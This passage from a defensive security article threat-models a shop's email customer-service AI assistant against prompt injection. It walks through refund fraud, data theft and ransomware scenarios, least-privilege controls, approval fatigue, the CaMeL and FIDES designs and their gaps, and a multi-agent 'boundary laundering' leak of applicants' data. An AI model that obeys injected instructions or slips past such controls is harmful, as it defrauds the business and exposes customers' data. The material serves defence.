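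The main assets are the customer records, the money available for refunds, and the internal documents, which include a wholesale price list. The shop also has to protect its ability to answer customers, and its mailbox, because customers trust messages from it. It also needs to protect the credentials that the assistant's tools use to log in to other systems and the log of the assistant's conversations, which are both easy to forget.

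| Data flow | What it carries | Outsiders' text in it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server to model | Sender's name, subject, body, attachments | All of it |
| Document store to model | Returns policy, product guides | Guides written by manufacturers |
| Order database to model | Orders, addresses, delivery notes | Anything a customer typed at the checkout |
| Model to refund function | Order number, amount | Values the model may have copied from the email |
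| Model to mail server | The reply | Anything the model has read |
| Application to log | Full text and tool calls | All of the above |

No outsider can call the refund function directly. But the model may pass it an order number or an amount taken from the email, so the function should trust those values no more than it would trust the email.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) work through a similar case, a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions and files returns. They consider an injection in the retailer's own documents unlikely as long as the document store contains no product reviews, partly because the company could find out which employee had planted it. The shop's document store is a little less safe than the retailer's because it includes manufacturers' guides.

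The sender of an email may not have written all of it. An honest customer might copy a complaint letter from a consumer-advice website without noticing that the page contains hidden instructions. The assistant would then receive an attacker's text from a customer with a real account and a real order.

### Assume that the model obeys the attacker

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives much the same advice as David C, which is to assume that an attacker can use every ability the agent has. The shop can therefore go through the assistant's tools and ask what an attacker would do with each, without having to predict the wording of an attack.

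| Attacker's goal | Worst result | OWASP category (2026) | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | The assistant discloses all 20,000 customer records | Sensitive information disclosure | The lookup returns only the sender's own orders |
| Fraud | The assistant pays refunds of any size to anyone who asks | Excessive agency | The refund function enforces limits, and an employee approves exceptions |
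| Ransomware | An attacker encrypts the order database and the documents | Excessive agency; supply chain | No tool can run programs or change files, and backups are offline |
| Lateral movement | An attacker reaches the accounts system or a supplier's agent | Excessive agency | Each tool has its own narrow login, and customers' text stays out of messages to other agents |

Prompt injection could be the entry point for all four, so the third column lists the category that best describes the weakness or the damage.

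### Whose rights should a lookup use?

The simplest way to build the order lookup is to give it one database account that can read every order. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the same mistake in a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can read everyone's. If the shop built its lookup this way, a single successful email could lead to the theft of the whole customer table.

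The usual remedy is to run each tool with the rights of the person making the request, using what Goel calls an "on-behalf-of" access token. This is awkward for a shop that works by email, because a sender's address doesn't prove who sent the email. The assistant could answer the first email with a link to the shop's ordinary login page. Once the customer logs in, the website issues an access token that lasts, say, 15 minutes and contains her customer number. When the model then calls the order lookup function, the function takes the customer number from the token and ignores any number the model supplies.

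If a thief sends 40 hostile emails and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The restricted lookup doesn't change that probability, but it limits the thief to his own record instead of 20,000. If he has stolen a customer's password, he can get her record too, but the password would already let him read it on the website.

A second, stricter rule is that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For the customer with the broken lamp, the two rules give the same result, because she both makes the request and writes the text. They differ when an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's complaints. The employee may read every order and the wholesale price list, so under the first rule the assistant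 may too. Under the second, it loses that access as soon as it opens a stranger's email. EchoLeak worked because Copilot kept its user's access while it read the attacker's message.

Software can apply this kind of rule by labelling data. In Microsoft's example, one email is readable by Alex and Priya, and another by Alex and Marco. A reply based on both may go only to people who could read both, so

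{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. The same calculation would stop the shop's assistant from using one customer's complaint in a reply to another.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental feature for developers that adds such labels. Each piece of text is labeled as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or more sensitive. Anything derived from several texts takes the most restrictive label among them, and the software checks the labels before each tool runs. It can block a tool that changes files once the agent has read anything untrusted. But developers have to label their data sources themselves, and the software treats any unlabeled source as trusted and public.

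A more basic problem with these labels is that every conversation the shop handles begins with a stranger's email, so every conversation is untrusted from the start. A refund function that refused untrusted requests would never pay a refund. The shop therefore has to let strangers' text influence some payments and decide how much money strangers could obtain this way.

### Limits that no email can change

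With a limit of $200 per refund, 40 attempts at a 5% success rate give an expected loss of

40 × 0.05 × $200 = $400

The shop has about a 13% chance of losing nothing and about a 5% chance of losing $1,000 or more. If the function accepted the $10,000 refund from Saboo and Dong's demonstration, the expected loss would be $20,000.

These figures assume that each success produces one refund. A customer with ten orders could get $1,990 from one successful email without breaking the $200 limit. The shop needs a few more rules in the refund function:

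- A refund may not exceed what the customer paid for the item.
- The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
- Each item can be refunded only once.
- Refunds to one customer may not exceed $200 in 30 days without an employee's approval.

Forty emails about the same $200 order can now produce at most one refund. The expected loss falls from $400 to about $174, which is 87% of $200. If the order was a $60 lamp, the expected loss falls to about $52. An attacker could open more accounts, but each would need a real purchase. The shop could also cap automatic refunds at $1,000 a day, which limits the damage if one of the other rules has a bug. An attacker who used up the cap would delay honest customers' refunds until an employee stepped in.

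A company can write such rules into the tool or enforce them at a gateway between the agent and its tools. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes such a gateway. Its sample rule lets only users with the role of refund agent call the refund tool, and only for amounts under $200. The shop would have to change "under" to "up to", or the gateway would reject a refund of exactly $200. To catch such mistakes, a company can run a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. AWS released the feature as a preview in December 2025, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the full release to 3 March.

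The sample rule checks each call separately, so it would allow all ten $199 refunds. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, which reproduces an AWS article, describes newer rules that add up what an agent has spent during a session and block the next purchase once the total reaches a budget. That helps if the customer makes all ten requests in one conversation. If she spreads them over ten emails on ten days, the total has to come from the shop's refund records.

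OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a donated project announced in September 2026, defines common places to attach such controls, so that a company can reuse the same controls on different agent platforms.

### Approval, and approval by habit

When a customer is legitimately owed more than $200, the assistant can prepare the refund for an employee to approve. OWASP advises building the approval into the tool that carries out the action, so that a malicious email cannot cause the model to skip it.

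The employee needs to see the order, the price paid and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken directly from the database. If she sees only the assistant's summary, an attacker who has fooled the model may fool her with the same story. Her approval should apply to one order and one amount, and the refund function should pay exactly that, or nothing if she doesn't answer.

People get worse at reviewing approval requests as they handle more of them. Microsoft writes that human approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance", and Goel also warns of approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices, which people stop reading once they find them annoying.

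The shop's losses could depend heavily on how carefully the employee reviews requests. Of 40 hostile emails that each ask for $1,000, two on average get past the model and reach her. If she reads carefully and approves 10% of fraudulent requests, the expected loss is $200. If she approves by habit and lets 80% through, it is $1,600. Both percentages are guesses, but approval clearly protects the shop little if nobody reads the requests.

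The best protection is to ask for approval rarely. If 30 customers a day want refunds and three of them want more than $200, the employee should see only those three. Microsoft makes a similar case for labels. They let an agent consult its user only when an action would break a rule, and they then show the user where the untrusted data came from. The shop could also occasionally add a made-up fraudulent request to the queue. If the employee approves it, the procedure needs to change.

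### Six ways to restrict an agent

All these controls are designed for a model that has already been fooled. Another approach is to design the application so that a fooled model can take fewer actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

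| Design | How it restricts the model | What the application loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data | The ability to change the plan midway |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details that don't fit the permitted answers |
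| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The planner cannot react to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program before anything reads the outside text | Cases that the program did not anticipate |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the user's message into a request, then removes the message | Replies that respond to the user's own words |

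Several of these designs, including "plan then execute", protect a trusted user from hostile documents. "Plan then execute" offers no protection if the hostile text is in the user's own message, because the model reads that message before it makes the plan. At the shop, attacks are most likely to come in the user's message. For their example of a furniture retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest only the action selector and context minimisation.

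They also consider a filter that rejects messages on unrelated subjects. It accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so an attacker can ask about a sofa and include the attack in the same email.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is the best-known example of the fifth design. Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It develops the dual-LLM idea that Willison proposed in 2023.

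To use it, the shop would have to treat the customer's email as data and write the task itself, for instance "Resolve this complaint under the returns policy." The planning model sees that task and a description of the tools, but not the email. It then writes a program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
claim = reader(email, "order number; fault from fixed list")
order = find_order(claim.order_number)
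if claim.fault == "arrived damaged":
    refund(order, order.price)
send_reply(order.customer, "damage letter")
```

The `reader` is the second model, called the quarantined model in CaMeL. It reads the email and returns the order number and the fault, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. The planner never sees the values that come back.

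The interpreter also attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and the labels, then allows or denies the call.

The program limits what a hostile email can do. If an attacker emails a demand for the wholesale price list, the attack will fail because no line of the program opens that document and the reader cannot add one. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. Like a parameterised query, it works whether or not anybody recognises the attack.

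The email can still influence which path the program takes. If the customer falsely writes that the lamp arrived broken, the program follows the refund branch, as its author intended. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and does not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity.

The email also supplies the order number, and a customer could give somebody else's. The program would then refund the wrong order even though every step ran as planned. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes such data-flow attacks from attacks on the plan, and notes that keeping the two models apart does not stop data-flow attacks. The labels and policies are there to address them. In this case, the policy should deny the refund unless the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

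The labels can also miss ways that an email affects a value. Suppose the program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions an injury. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` stays at "no", and CaMeL's interpreter may label it as trusted even though it depends on what the email said. Peters-Gill and colleagues report this criticism and accept that it applies to their own extension of CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write.

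### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

In the original 2025 tests, CaMeL was much more secure than marking outside text or restricting the available tools, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL.

Their own tests in 2026 showed a larger drop in performance. They gave 112 industrial maintenance tasks to systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. With CaMeL on each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

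Most failures happened because CaMeL's planner had to write the whole program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner included. If the lamp customer adds that her second parcel never came, the program above will ignore it. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so developers must document every tool in more detail.

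The researchers measured security on a different benchmark, with 949 attacks per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Almost all of the average improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 had no room to improve, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might well succeed against it. A company that uses a recent model would therefore give up some usefulness for a benefit that hardly appears on this benchmark. The case for CaMeL is that its protection should also hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

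Vendors are adopting parts of this approach at different speeds. AWS sells its policy gateway as a finished service. Microsoft's FIDES includes a quarantined model, but the company still called it experimental in May 2026. FIDES support in GitHub's command-line coding agent covers only some tools.

### What the shop could build

A complaint about a damaged lamp follows much the same steps every time, so a programmer can write the program once and test it, and the shop doesn't need a model to write it. CaMeL makes more sense for an employee's assistant, whose tasks might vary from comparing suppliers to arranging a meeting.

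The shop could split its assistant into three parts. First, a model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with an order number, a reason from a list of eight, and what the customer wants. Ordinary code then checks the login, looks up the order and applies the refund rules. Finally, a second model writes the reply from the form, the order and the returns policy, without seeing the email.

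The third step is context minimisation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with a customer who asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The software turns the question into a database query and removes the message, so the model that writes the answer never reads the argument for a discount. The form has to be strict, because a box for "other comments" would pass the attacker's text to the second model, and so would a delivery note if the code included it with the order.

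The replies would be less personal. A customer who writes that the lamp was a present for her mother's birthday on Friday would get a polite letter about damaged goods that doesn't mention the birthday. Employees would also have to answer the emails that don't fit the form. If that is one in five, they would answer 60 emails a day, which takes four hours at four minutes each, compared with 20 hours for all 300 without the assistant.

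### Other agents and other machines

The shop's assistant also exchanges messages with the ordering agent at the lamp's manufacturer, and running CaMeL on each agent does not protect such an exchange. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. The test task was to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. Hostile text in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into its written request to the third, which treated the request as instructions from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

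The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They had not set any policies on where data could go, and such a policy might have blocked the email if the handover had preserved the labels. Their solution gives each agent two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner never reads. With this solution, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

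The shop cannot make the manufacturer use this protocol, but it can have ordinary code write the order messages, each containing only a product code, a quantity and an order number.

An attacker might also use the assistant's credentials to reach other systems. Each tool should therefore have its own login, stored where the model cannot read it. The order lookup needs permission only to read orders. OWASP gives the example of a tool that only reads data but connects with an account that can also change and delete it. If the order lookup's account is read-only, an attacker cannot use an email to make the assistant delete the orders and then demand a ransom for them.

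Ransomware could still get in through a flaw in the server that runs the assistant, as it did in the JadePuffer attack. The shop therefore also needs conventional defences, including an offline backup that it has practised restoring. The programmers' coding agent needs a separate threat model because it can run commands.

### The remaining risks

Customers can still lie about a cracked lamp. A false report contains no prompt injection, and the form will record it as written. The shop had this problem before it had an assistant, and the limit on refunds per customer keeps each liar's gains small. Someone may also get the assistant to say something absurd and post it online, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack". The model's supplier could still have a breach. The programmer may also have made a mistake in one of the rules, so the shop should test them without the model,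 by calling each tool directly with the worst values it can think of.

The shop can probably accept the remaining risk from refunds, because the assistant saves 16 hours of work a day, worth $320 at $20 an hour, and an attack with 40 emails about one order costs at most $200. That would no longer hold if the assistant could change suppliers' bank details. Even if each hostile email had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 40 would succeed about a third of the time, and one diverted invoice might cost $50,000. A low payment limit wouldn't help, because it would also block genuine invoices of that size. An employee should make any changes to bank details after phoning the supplier.

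An LLM is also a poor choice if an employee has to check everything it does, since checking a refund properly takes about as long as deciding it. Sometimes the shop can use an ordinary returns page instead of a model. The customer could log in, choose the lamp from her list of orders, tick "arrived damaged" and attach a photograph. The same refund rules would apply, and she would have nowhere to type an instruction.
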